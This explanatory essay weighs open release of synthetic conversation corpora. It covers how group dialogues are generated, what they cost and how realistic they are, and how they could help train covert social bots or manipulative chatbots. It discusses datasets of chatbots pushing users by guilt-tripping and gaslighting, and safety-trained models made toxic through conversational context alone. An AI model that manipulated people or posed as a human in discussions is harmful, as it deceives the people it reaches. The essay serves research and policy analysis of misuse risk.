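# Synthetic conversation data and manipulative bots: the misuse risk and the dispute over open release

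## What synthetic conversation data is and why its release is disputed

A synthetic conversation corpus is a collection of dialogues written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than by people. Researchers use these collections to train and test other software, such as programs that spot bullying in a group chat, work out who is talking to whom, or help a moderator calm a thread. Recordings of real conversations would often work better, but they contain private information and take time to collect. Some conversations, such as teenagers tormenting a classmate or a fraudster talking on the phone, are also very hard to record. A model can write thousands of dialogues for a small fraction of what it costs to recruit people, and many makers then put their collections online for anyone to download.

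The dispute is over whether synthetic conversation data should be openly available to download. Data that helps a program follow a conversation might also help a program join one under a false identity, and some of the people who make the data have raised this concern themselves.

### The makers' own warnings

Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, had language models write group arguments about abortion, the death penalty and similar topics, partly so that researchers would not have to share real social media users' posts. In their remarks on ethics, they concede that such conversations could do harm if used for "training malicious agents in social conversation scenarios". Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), who simulate online discussions to test automated facilitators,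 similarly warn in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* that malicious actors could use synthetic discussions to train models for unethical tasks. Their simulations also got safety-trained models to behave toxically through conversational context alone, and they warn that others could use the same method to poison real discussions.

The worry predates the current generation of models. In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) released 20,000 two-person chats between invented characters. Their method generates candidate conversations, keeps those that best meet a chosen objective, and uses them as examples for the next round. They point out that somebody could choose a hateful objective, build a harmful dataset and train a malicious model on it, but add that such datasets and models can also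 serve as filters.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, raise a slightly different concern, which doesn't involve training a bot. They used 35 models to write comments under YouTube videos and found that the comments became more varied when they mixed several models and gave each a theme or tone. They note that the same technique could produce convincing comment threads at scale, to inflate engagement or spread disinformation. It also worked on newer videos for which they had no human comments to draw on, which they think makes such misuse even easier.

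These warnings show that well-informed people find the misuse plausible, but they provide very little evidence of how likely it is or how much a published corpus would contribute to it. Penzo and colleagues give their warning in one sentence, with no experiment to support it. They still published their code and data, as did Tsirmpas and colleagues and Jandaghi and colleagues, which is consistent with thinking the risk is real but small.

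### Group talk, social bots and manipulative agents

A multi-party conversation has more than two participants, and each message has one or more addressees. Penzo and colleagues therefore store the speaker, the text and the addressees of every turn. In a two-person chat, every message is for the other person, but in a larger group each participant has to judge whether a remark was meant for them, whether to answer it, and whom to answer. Social media records are a poor guide to who is being addressed because platforms mostly store which post replied to which. Penzo and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models handled group conversation badly, and Tsirmpas and colleagues found that their simulated participants hardly ever chose to stay silent. Corpora with good addressee information could help both honest and dishonest developers fix these weaknesses, although the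 much stronger models of late 2026 may need the help less.

Two commonly discussed kinds of misuse are social bots and manipulative conversational agents. A social bot is an automated account that takes part in online discussion while passing for a person. (Tripto and colleagues mention that Meta is exploring AI "users" for its platforms, but an account that openly says it is an AI would not count.) A social bot may not need to change the mind of anyone it talks to, as long as onlookers come to think an opinion is common. A manipulative conversational agent is a chatbot that steers a person's beliefs, choices or disclosures by deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses, typically working on one person at a time. Skill at group conversation is most useful for social bots, while manipulative agents benefit more from examples of pressure, and most of all from information about which examples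 worked.

### From a corpus to a harm

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. At each turn of a conversation, the training software gives the model the messages so far, compares its prediction of the next message with the one in the corpus, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make the corpus message more probable. The procedure does not measure whether a message persuaded anyone.

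A reward model can supply that measurement. It is a separate model trained on scored replies to predict how well a new reply will achieve some goal. A developer can have a chatbot draft several replies and send only the one with the highest predicted score.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces replies, each reply gets a score from a reward model or a real-world result, and training changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers don't have to write ideal replies in advance, but they do need scores, and if the goal is persuasion, trustworthy scores have to come from real people at some point.

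A corpus of synthetic conversations can lead to harm in several steps. Someone generates the conversations and publishes them. A misuser trains a model on them, then deploys it through fake accounts or an app, where it reaches and affects people. The corpus helps the misuser train the model, but not open accounts, get past a platform's checks or find an audience, which may well be harder.

A misuser can also skip training and simply prompt an existing model, which means giving it instructions in ordinary language. The scenario that Tripto and colleagues describe needs only prompting. Every synthetic corpus is evidence of how much prompting can do, since a model wrote its contents on request. A misuser who wants training data can also generate it rather than wait for a researcher to publish it, since the four models that Penzo and colleagues used are small and anyone can download them.

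The dispute is over marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what misusers could already do. That risk is not obviously zero. A company that hosts a strong model can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody monitors a small fine-tuned model running on the misuser's own machine. A published corpus also often comes with filtering and human labelling that a misuser would otherwise have to pay for or do without.

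### Four kinds of corpus

The marginal risk of releasing conversation data plausibly differs a good deal between at least four kinds of it, though much of the argument treats them as one.

Ordinary group talk is the mildest kind of synthetic conversation data. In the corpus of Penzo and colleagues, four to six invented speakers exchange about fifteen messages on one of 38 controversial topics, each starting from an assigned stance. Annotators who read a sample saw no toxic language. Tsirmpas and colleagues offer 720 discussions with 18,900 comments under an open licence and suggest that others use them to fine-tune facilitator models, though some of the simulated participants play trolls. The content of most of this material is hard to object to, so the objection has to be that a model might learn from it the general skill of holding a political position in a group without sounding out of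 place.

Dialogues labelled with manipulation tactics pose a more direct misuse risk. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, had three language models write conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to push the user towards a particular choice, such as a premium subscription or a vote in a referendum, using one of seven tactics, including guilt-tripping, gaslighting and peer pressure. Seven paid annotators then reviewed 553 of the conversations. The dataset is meant for training detectors, but someone could also use the labels to pick out the guilt-tripping examples and train a manipulative bot on them.

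The labels are less reliable than they look, however, which should limit both uses. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, annotators reached 0.80 on whether a chatbot was being manipulative at all, but only 0.24 on whether it was gaslighting. Similar human-written material also exists, such as the MultiManip collection in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which contains group conversations from reality-show transcripts, labeled for manipulation.

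Outcome-labelled dialogue is a conversation stored with a measurement of its effect on a real person, such as a change of opinion. Contro and colleagues list several earlier datasets, including PersuasionForGood, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. In it, one participant tried to persuade another to give to charity, and the researchers recorded what the other person gave. Both participants were human, and at least the one being persuaded has to be, because a simulated user has no real money or opinions.

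*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study that ran synthetic dialogues alongside experiments on people, shows this limitation. Because the synthetic dialogues exposed no real person, the researchers could prompt the model to behave more adversarially than human studies allowed, but they could not measure whether the behaviour would have worked. A reward model for persuasion needs these outcome labels, and prompting cannot produce them. The case for caution is therefore probably strongest for data with outcome labels, even though it is the least synthetic of the four kinds.

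Some synthetic dialogues imitate a specific abuse. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) published *SynBullying*, a set of 120 group chats in which eleven fictional teenagers play a victim, two bullies and the supporters of either side. They present it as an ethically safer alternative to collecting such exchanges from minors, which is hard to dispute. How toxic the chats are depends heavily on which model wrote them. An automatic classifier flagged 2% of messages as toxic in the chats by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 15% in those by Meta's Llama 3.3 and 40% in those by xAI's Grok-2, compared with 19% in a set that real teenagers had role-played.

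Some corpora consist of fraud conversations. For part of *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), one model agent played the caller, another played the potential victim, and a third managed the exchange. This content is harmful on its face, and a misuser might not need to train a model, because a person can read a scam script aloud. However, insults and scam scripts were not scarce before language models.

### What counts as dual use

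Researchers usually discuss this under the heading of dual use, a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military applications. That definition fits bullying data badly. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, and then proposed a different one. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research products, such as code, data and models, that were made without harmful intent. Reuse is malicious when someone uses the product to harm people, particularly marginalised groups.

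The definition of dual use excludes unintended side effects, such as translation software reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes projects whose main use is already harmful, and the prediction of reoffending is classed as one of these. This makes the line fairly clear for conversation data. Tsirmpas and colleagues also worry that language models could skew moderation towards the demographic groups that dominate their training data, which is a real problem but not dual use. If an influence operation downloaded their discussions to train bots, that would be dual use. *SynBullying* falls within the definition despite its contents, because its makers built it for detection. Whether something is dual use depends on what the maker and the reuser intend, not on how unpleasant the text is.

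The definition seems awkward for this topic because Kaffee and colleagues count violence as harm but exclude "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power perceive as justified. A government that runs social bots against its critics presumably thinks itself justified, so a literal reading might exclude its actions from harm, which Kaffee and colleagues almost certainly did not intend. The definition also doesn't address the size of a harm. A dataset's maker can use it to decide whether a certain misuse belongs to the category, but not whether publishing the dataset makes that misuse more likely.

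People who agree on the definition still disagree about release, and they fall roughly into three camps. Those who favour open release argue that published data helps honest researchers and builders of detectors (programs that classify text or accounts as human or machine) more than it helps misusers, who can prompt a model anyway. Those who favour withholding reply that nobody can recall a file once it is public, so makers should keep back whatever could do serious damage. The scam-detection model in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), for example, stayed on a closed network at the Korean National Police Agency. Those who favour gated access would release data only to applicants whom the maker approves or who accept stated conditions. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) took this approach with its chatbot conversations, requiring approval and a licence that forbids certain uses.

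## How group conversations are generated and what they cost

How much a published corpus saves someone who wants to misuse it depends partly on how hard it is to make one. Generating the text is now very cheap. Getting the structure of a group conversation right takes more care, and nobody has yet matched the variety of a real group of people.

Large synthetic corpora have existed for several years. *SODA* (2022) was a "million-scale" collection of dialogues that researchers made by distillation, which means collecting a large model's output to train smaller ones. In *Training Chatbots*, Stevens describes a dataset of 1.5 million conversations from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation. This is almost certainly the same collection. Synthetic group conversations came later. Penzo and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to generate them in written form,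 from 2023, and those conversations had at most three participants.

### One pass or turn by turn

Penzo and colleagues compared two methods. In one-pass generation, the model receives one set of instructions specifying the topic, the number of speakers and messages, and how many speakers take each side. It then returns every message with its author and addressees, followed by a list of the speakers and their stances.

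Turn-by-turn generation splits the work into many small requests to the same model. The model first invents the speakers and gives each a stance. For each turn, it picks who speaks and to whom in one request and writes the message in another. The software adds the turn to the history and sends the longer history with the next request. A conversation with five speakers and 15 messages therefore takes something like 35 requests instead of one.

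In one-pass generation, a model writes the whole conversation at once. Turn-by-turn generation is closer to what a social bot does, because a bot can't write other people's messages and has to respond to them. But even turn by turn, a single model writes every participant's messages and decides who speaks next, which is much easier than joining a conversation among strangers.

The same rules applied to both methods. Each conversation needed four to six speakers, 15 messages of at most 50 words, and a fixed split between supporters and opponents, such as three against two. Every listed speaker had to contribute at least once, nobody could address themselves, and the model could not add speakers partway through. The opening message went to everyone, so that each conversation formed one connected network. When scoring the results, the researchers also accepted conversations with fewer than 15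 messages if they averaged at least two per speaker.

The researchers phrased each of their 38 topics as one progressive and one conservative statement, for a total of 76. They combined these with six ways of dividing the speakers and three wordings of the instructions, and generated 75 conversations for each combination. That comes to 76 × 6 × 3 × 75 = 102,600 conversations for each model and method, or about 820,000 in all.

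### How often the models followed the rules

The four models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what is possible now. The table gives the share of conversations that met every constraint.

| Model | One pass | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20.3% | 77.7% |
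| Llama 3.1 | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.04% | 19.4% |
| Ministral | 4.3% | 0.9% |

When the better models generated a whole conversation in one pass, they mostly went wrong on the number of speakers and the split of opinion. Qwen2.5 returned correctly formatted output 91% of the time, but only 39% of its conversations had the right number of speakers and only 23% had the right split of opinion. When it generated conversations turn by turn, those two figures rose to 99.6% and 84%. Penzo and colleagues suggest that models are more precise when they produce several short outputs than one long one. It probably also helps that the model settles on the speakers before it writes the first turn.

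Ministral did even worse turn by turn than in one pass, so turn-by-turn generation isn't always better. One-pass results also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Qwen2.5's one-pass success rate ranged from 14% to 32% across the three versions, compared with 75% to 80% turn by turn.

These success rates matter more to researchers than to a misuser. A researcher studying how group size affects an argument needs exactly five speakers when they ask for five, but a misuser who wants realistic quarrels to train a bot on could still use many of the failed conversations.

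The one-pass method was also much faster. Qwen2.5 took 1,128 minutes of computing (about 19 hours) to generate its 102,600 one-pass conversations and 8,824 minutes (about six days) to generate the turn-by-turn set. If both runs used the same hardware, the one-pass method produced about 18 fully compliant conversations a minute and the turn-by-turn method about nine, even though four in five one-pass conversations were not fully compliant. The gap was similar for Llama 3.1. However, turn-by-turn messages were longer, averaging 14 words against 10 for Qwen2.5 and 27 against 12 for Llama 3.1, so the two methods were about equally fast when measured in words.

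Conversations generated turn by turn were also less repetitive. The rate at which word sequences recurred across conversations on the same topic fell from 18.1 to 11.1 for Llama 3.1, but only from 14.4 to 13.4 for Qwen2.5.

### How good the conversations are

Two annotators read 96 of the conversations that met every constraint, 24 for each pairing of the two methods with the two better models. They scored each conversation on six qualities from 1 to 5. Naturalness averaged between 4.0 and 4.5, depending on the model and method. The lowest scores, between 3.5 and 3.9, were for whether each message addressed the smallest group that made sense. No model or method was consistently better.

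The naturalness scores deserve little weight because the two annotators' agreement on them was 0.00, no better than chance. The annotators also rated no real conversations for comparison, so the scores can't show that a reader would mistake the synthetic ones for real. They did agree closely (0.81) on whether speakers kept to their assigned stance.

Penzo and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o3-mini model as a judge. Its scores matched the human scores well only on whether speakers kept to their stance. They had no clear relation to the human scores on the precision of addressees, a quality specific to group conversation. A large corpus can therefore be checked automatically for some qualities but not others.

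The researchers compared the synthetic conversations with 13,714 real ones from Ubuntu chat channels, where people help each other with software problems. Each real conversation had 15 messages and four to six speakers. The researchers treated each conversation as a network, with people as points and messages as links, and measured five properties, such as how many others each person talked to, how often pairs went back and forth, and how often three people were all connected to each other. The synthetic conversations scored higher on all five.

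The researchers treat this as a success because they wanted richer interaction than social media data offers, but it doesn't show that the conversations are realistic. In a technical support channel, one person asks and a few answer, so the network is sparse, and datasets of this kind often record only explicit replies. The synthetic conversations had a divisive topic and began with a message to everyone, and the model was instructed to vary the number of addressees. A fairer test would compare them with real political arguments labelled for addressees, but such data is scarce, which is why the researchers generated their own.

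### Simulating a discussion forum

Tsirmpas and colleagues wanted to try out AI facilitators before testing them on people, so the participants in each conversation had to react to each other and to the facilitator as it went on.

Each discussion has seven participants. The software gives each one a persona from an existing collection based on US census data, with details such as age, gender and education. It randomly makes some of them trolls. The discussion opens with real comments from heated online arguments, which set the topic and tone. The same model then plays every participant and the facilitator, who gets a chance to speak after each comment. The simulated participants used their personas, telling personal stories and citing invented credentials to support their opinions.

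The software, not the model, decides who speaks next. It picks the first two speakers at random. After that:

- with probability 0.4, the person who spoke before the last speaker gets to reply;
- with probability 0.6, the software picks a random participant other than the last speaker.

The random pick can also select the person who spoke before last, so with seven participants that person speaks next about half the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). Raising the 0.4 probability produces long exchanges between two or three people, and lowering it produces discussions in which participants barely respond to each other. Tsirmpas and colleagues chose the 60/40 split by trial and error, and it had no consistent effect on how varied the comments were.

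The researchers needed such a rule because the models almost never declined to speak. When given a choice between commenting and staying silent, the participant models commented 97.3% of the time. Four of the six models commented every time, and the lowest rate was 84.3%, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The facilitators also stepped in at nearly every opportunity, despite instructions to do so only when necessary. There is no human figure to compare this with, because platforms don't record who read a comment and decided not to answer, but most readers plainly don't reply to everything in a thread.

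Ordinary software could partly hide this weakness in a real social bot. A random number generator can decide when an account posts, as it does in the simulator. It is harder to pick the moments when a person would have had something to say, and none of the six models showed much sign of that skill. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

The simulator deliberately shows each participant only the last three comments, whereas the turn-by-turn method of Penzo and colleagues supplies the whole history. This keeps every request small and cheap, and Tsirmpas and colleagues cite earlier work in which recent comments were enough for a sensible reply. But a participant can't hold someone to a remark from ten comments earlier, as people in real arguments often do.

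### What it costs

Tsirmpas and colleagues estimated the cost of one discussion under four arrangements. For people, they assumed seven participants who each spend five minutes at $12 an hour, plus a 33% recruitment platform fee, for a total of 7 × $1.00 × 1.33 = $9.31. For a commercial model, they multiplied the expected amount of text by OpenAI's prices in early 2026. For locally run models, they counted electricity and, for a dedicated server, hardware wear.

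The right-hand column of the table applies these rates to about 80,000 usable conversations, roughly the number Qwen2.5 produced when generating turn by turn (77.7% of 102,600). The human figures assume that every conversation is usable, while the machine figures cover all 102,600 conversations needed to get about 80,000 usable ones.

| Who writes the discussion | Cost per discussion | About 80,000 usable conversations |
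|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | $9.31 | $745,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | $0.248 | $25,400 |
| Small and large open models on a server | $0.033 | $3,400 |
| Small open models on an ordinary computer | $0.005 | $560 |

These figures are rough, and the conversations in the two studies differ greatly in length. A discussion in the dataset published by Tsirmpas and colleagues averages about 1,400 words, in 26 comments of about 54 words each. A turn-by-turn conversation that Qwen2.5 generated for Penzo and colleagues has about 210 words. The table therefore probably overstates the cost of a corpus like theirs. The cost would fall by less than the sevenfold difference in length, because their method needs extra requests to choose speakers and sends the model a growing conversation history.

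The GPT-5.1 figure looks too high even for the longer discussions. The calculation assumes 294 words per comment, but the average in the published data is 54. With that average, the same formula gives about six cents per discussion, or $6,400 for the whole corpus. Small local models would then be about 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.1, not 44 times as the paper reports. GPT-5.1 might also break fewer rules than Qwen2.5 did, which would reduce the waste.

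The figure for small models, on the other hand, understates what a project costs. It leaves out the price of the computer and covers only the final runs. Tsirmpas and colleagues say that earlier versions of their experiments could have made the total five to ten times higher, which would raise the $560 to roughly $2,800 to $5,600, excluding salaries. The human figure is probably too low as well, since five minutes is hardly enough to read a 1,400-word discussion and write a share of it.

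Even with these corrections, a corpus that would cost most of a million dollars to collect from paid volunteers costs at most a few tens of thousands to generate, and quite possibly less than a thousand. This matters for marginal risk because it makes computing costs a small part of what a misuser saves by downloading a corpus. The design work and checking are probably worth more.

### Where the output is unlike human talk

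Synthetic discussions tend to be repetitive. Tsirmpas and colleagues reproduce one in which three participants in a row answer the facilitator with some version of "Are you kidding me?" To measure repetition, they find the longest sequence of words that each pair of comments shares in the same order, and convert it to an overlap score. A discussion's diversity is one minus its average overlap. Low diversity means participants repeat each other, and very high diversity suggests they are talking past each other.

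Most of the six models missed the human range. The larger Llama and Mistral models repeated themselves more than people do, while the larger Qwen model wrote comments that had little to do with one another. The researchers conclude that only the small Qwen model came reasonably close. In their side experiments, however, the larger Qwen model was closer to human discussions in nearly every comparison, so it isn't clear which model is best. Personas brought all six models modestly closer to human variety. The simulated discussions matched the human averages for toxicity and comment length but varied too little around them, so they contained too few of the unusual comments found in real forums.

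Tripto and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing models. They used comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, before language models could have written any of them. For each video, they generated comments with either one model or up to about 15, with or without assigned themes taken from the human comments.

They give a mathematical argument for why mixing models should increase variety. Let ε be the amount by which two comments from the same model resemble each other more than two comments from different models do. If K models contribute equally, the variety of the mixture exceeds the average variety of the individual models by at least (1 − 1/K) × ε. The guaranteed gain is half of ε with two models, 80% with five and 93% with fifteen, so most of it comes from the first few. The guarantee is only relative to the average model, so a mixture could still be less varied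 than its most varied model.

In the experiments, variety rose sharply with the first few extra models and then levelled off. Models from the same company resembled each other more than models from different companies did. Making one model's word choices more random barely increased variety. Assigning themes widened the range of subjects most, while mixing models most widened the range of tone, such as humour, sarcasm and emotion. Human comments were still the most varied on every type of measure.

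In small sets, the better synthetic mixtures were about as varied as human comments, and sometimes more so, but their variety fell faster than that of human comments as the sets grew. In a study of 30 videos, people who read ten comments at a time rated the themed mixture close to the human comments on diversity and relevance, but lower on naturalness and authenticity. A casual reader who looks at the top of a thread might therefore notice nothing odd, while somebody who analysed the whole thread would have more evidence that the comments were synthetic. The study left out replies, so it shows whether models can imitate a crowd reacting to a video, but not people arguing with each other.

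The evidence so far suggests that newer models haven't solved the problem. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) generated tutoring sessions and emotional support conversations with GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained a classifier to separate the results from real conversations, using features such as message length, how often the tutor explained or asked questions, and how long the student stayed confused. On a scale where 0 means the classifier can't tell them apart and 100 means it separates them perfectly, tutoring sessions that GPT-5.6-terra wrote whole scored 97. On a separate measure of how much of the range of real sessions they covered, they scored 0.09, against 0.96 for a fresh sample of real sessions.

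Planning the structure first helped a lot. Asthana and colleagues trained a small network on real conversations to produce sequences of moves, such as a tutor's question followed by a confused answer, roughly as often as they really occur. The language model then only had to put each move into words. Coverage rose to 0.57, and the classifier's score fell to 81. When the researchers took the sequence of moves directly from real conversations, the score was still 45 for tutoring and 73 for emotional support, almost entirely because of surface features such as message length.

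These were two-person conversations with an expert, so the numbers may not carry over to group arguments. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the unaided models, because they labelled their own moves while the planned conversations kept the labels from the plan. But the result fits Penzo and colleagues' finding, with much weaker models, that separating the structure of a conversation from its wording gives better results than asking for both at once.

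It is less clear how much the lack of variety reduces the data's value for training. Asthana and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a tutor had resolved a student's confusion. On a score where 1 is perfect, classifiers trained on real sessions reached 0.79, those trained on sessions that GPT-5.6-terra wrote whole reached 0.50, and those trained on the planned ones reached 0.65. Tripto and colleagues, however, found that a program for recognising emotions in comments learned about as well from synthetic comments as from human ones (0.62 to 0.64, against 0.64). Short comments with an obvious emotion are presumably easier to imitate than the course of a long conversation. A bot that has to keep up with a group conversation needs to learn something more like the latter, so a corpus covering only a narrow part of real behaviour would probably teach it a narrow repertoire.

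## The case for releasing the data openly

The most direct argument for open release, and one of Penzo and colleagues' motives, is that a synthetic corpus can replace one made of real people's posts. Researchers usually get written group conversations from social media, and sharing those conversations means sharing what particular people wrote, often without asking them. People can object to this very strongly, as they did to one dataset in November 2024.

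### The Bluesky posts

Daniel van Strien works at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 26 November, he uploaded a million posts from the social network Bluesky for research and experiments, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The posts came from a public Bluesky feed, but each included its author's account identifier. Hundreds of people complained. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes accusations of theft and death threats. By the next day, van Strien had removed the posts and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

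The removal achieved little. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reports that other people soon uploaded sets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some apparently to annoy those who had complained. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that under European data protection law, personal data isn't free to use just because it's public, though the law doesn't cover every collector.

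Most of these objections don't apply to a synthetic corpus, because its speakers are invented and there is no real person to identify or ask for consent. The episode also suggests that withdrawing a dataset does little good when anyone can collect the same material again, although the publicity probably prompted some of the copies.

Researchers can also handle real posts more carefully. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, uses real threads from Reddit and other sites but replaces usernames with pseudonyms and removes the identifying details its creators found. This helps, but a reader can sometimes find the author of a public post by searching for its exact words.

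Synthetic data doesn't entirely remove the privacy problem. Penzo and colleagues concede that it is "not fully solved", because the best models were trained on social media and may include personal data in their output. Asthana and colleagues warn that generating conversations from real data doesn't by itself guarantee privacy. Some methods also use real posts directly. Tsirmpas and colleagues, for example, open each simulated discussion with real comments.

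Simpler data can be released with stronger privacy protection. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) presents a public dataset derived from real users of an advertising system that infers interests from browsing. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the published result. Researchers who generate conversations with a ready-made model can't offer that guarantee because they don't control the model's training data.

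Even so, a model that occasionally repeats a personal detail exposes far fewer people than a file of a million posts with account identifiers, and anyone who prompts the same model already runs that risk. The privacy argument has a bigger weakness, which is that it supports generating synthetic conversations more than publishing them. An unpublished synthetic corpus protects the same people. Publishing it adds to their privacy only if it saves other researchers from collecting real posts.

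### Checking results and sharing the cost

Publication also lets other people check the work. For example, because Tsirmpas and colleagues published their discussions, any reader can see that their cost estimate for GPT-5.1 assumes overlong comments. Tripto and colleagues make a similar case for openness about methods, which they hope will lead to safer text generation and better detection.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe related benefits of models that anyone can download. They point out that researchers need both the training data and the model to trace how a bias in one carries over to the other. They also complain that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes experiments impossible to repeat. A stored corpus, at least, remains available after the model that generated it is retired.

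Open release would most help research groups with small budgets. *SimSpark* (2025), which presents a social media simulator, notes that platforms limit how much data researchers can download and charge substantial fees for more. Researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) described how they were coping with the loss of free access, and one worried that platforms could use the language of privacy to restrict access further. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that existing datasets on facilitation are few and generally small, and collecting new data from people costs far more than simulating it.

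Supporters of openness also argue that secrecy favours the well funded. A large platform has its own users' conversations, and a government can pay for its own experiments, but a volunteer moderator or a small university department depends on what others publish.

Synthetic data cannot answer all of these groups' questions. *Y Social* (2024), which describes another simulated platform, presents such tools as a complement to studies of real behaviour, not a substitute for them. A moderation researcher can use a synthetic corpus to test whether a program works at all, but not to measure how often real users behave a certain way.

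### The marginal-risk argument

These benefits might not justify publication if it did serious harm, so the case for openness depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds. Later work on open models often uses the framework from Kapoor and colleagues to assess this.

The marginal risk of publishing a corpus is the expected harm from manipulation and fake accounts if the maker publishes it, minus the expected harm if the maker doesn't. Some harm is expected even without publication, because misusers who can't download the corpus will turn to their next best option. The marginal risk can be negative, because people may use the published data to build defences that reduce the harm.

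Suppose 100 groups want to run political bots. Without the corpus, 90 would succeed, and publishing it would enable two more. If half of those 92 groups download the corpus, an investigator would find it behind 46 campaigns, even though publication made only two of them possible. A full calculation of publication's effect would also include any improvement in the other campaigns.

An assessor who follows Kapoor and colleagues works through six steps:

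1. Name the threat and the people who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what harm the release would add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of kinds of misuse such as disinformation and phishing, and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete assessment isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough to show that openness increases the risk. The warnings from makers of conversation data mostly cover only the first step of such an assessment.

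The framework doesn't always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but open models tuned to depict a particular person made it much easier for non-experts.

The argument for open release is stronger for synthetic data of ordinary group conversations than for models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which most misusers couldn't afford. A corpus like that of Penzo and colleagues might cost a few thousand dollars to regenerate, and their paper explains how, so publishing the paper but withholding the data would offer very little protection against misuse.

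People who misuse a model by prompting it instead of training their own don't need a hosting company's permission either, because they can download one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, whose safeguards are much easier to remove.

This argument still rests on what misusers would probably do instead, and it needs evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the added risk from open models as unsettled.

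Advocates of openness usually want doubts of this kind resolved in favour of release. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes that powerful open models "should be permitted by default" and restricted only where the evidence of unacceptable risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. That rule is reasonable if mistakes are small or reversible. Kapoor and colleagues don't go as far. They say their framework can't be used to make release decisions, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

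### Objections to reasoning on the margin

Most critics of marginal risk have AI companies in mind. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had safety policies that referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards on the grounds that a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept this argument. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's comparison of its gpt-oss models with existing ones for relying on "a moving target".

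Small increases in harm add up. If each of twenty corpora raised the total harm by 1%, together they would raise it by about 22%, even though no single release looked serious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring increases against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available rather than with the world before modern AI.

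Releasing many datasets of ordinary synthetic conversations adds roughly no risk in total, because each one adds roughly none. Fake conversation is much cheaper to produce than it was in 2020, but models caused that change, and researchers can't reverse it by withholding a dataset. The concern that small risks add up has more force where datasets are worth more together than apart. For instance, several small collections of outcome-labelled dialogue might be enough to train a reward model that none of them could support alone.

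The other common objection is moral. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* raises the question of whether a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic becomes acceptable once a second laboratory is equally careless. The first laboratory's carelessness would plainly still be unacceptable. A dataset maker who says "someone else will publish this anyway" is making a similar excuse. Saying "misusers can already make this themselves" is different, because if that is true, very little would change even if every researcher held back.

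### When publication helps the defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, draw much the same distinction. They say publication matters less if an attacker could discover the same thing independently. But they don't count the likelihood that another researcher will publish it, because they argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

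In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote of such models that "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers could guard against malicious use.

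Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software security is misleading. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which no update can fix. A detector may help, but attackers can train models to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse, on balance, in a significant fraction of cases.

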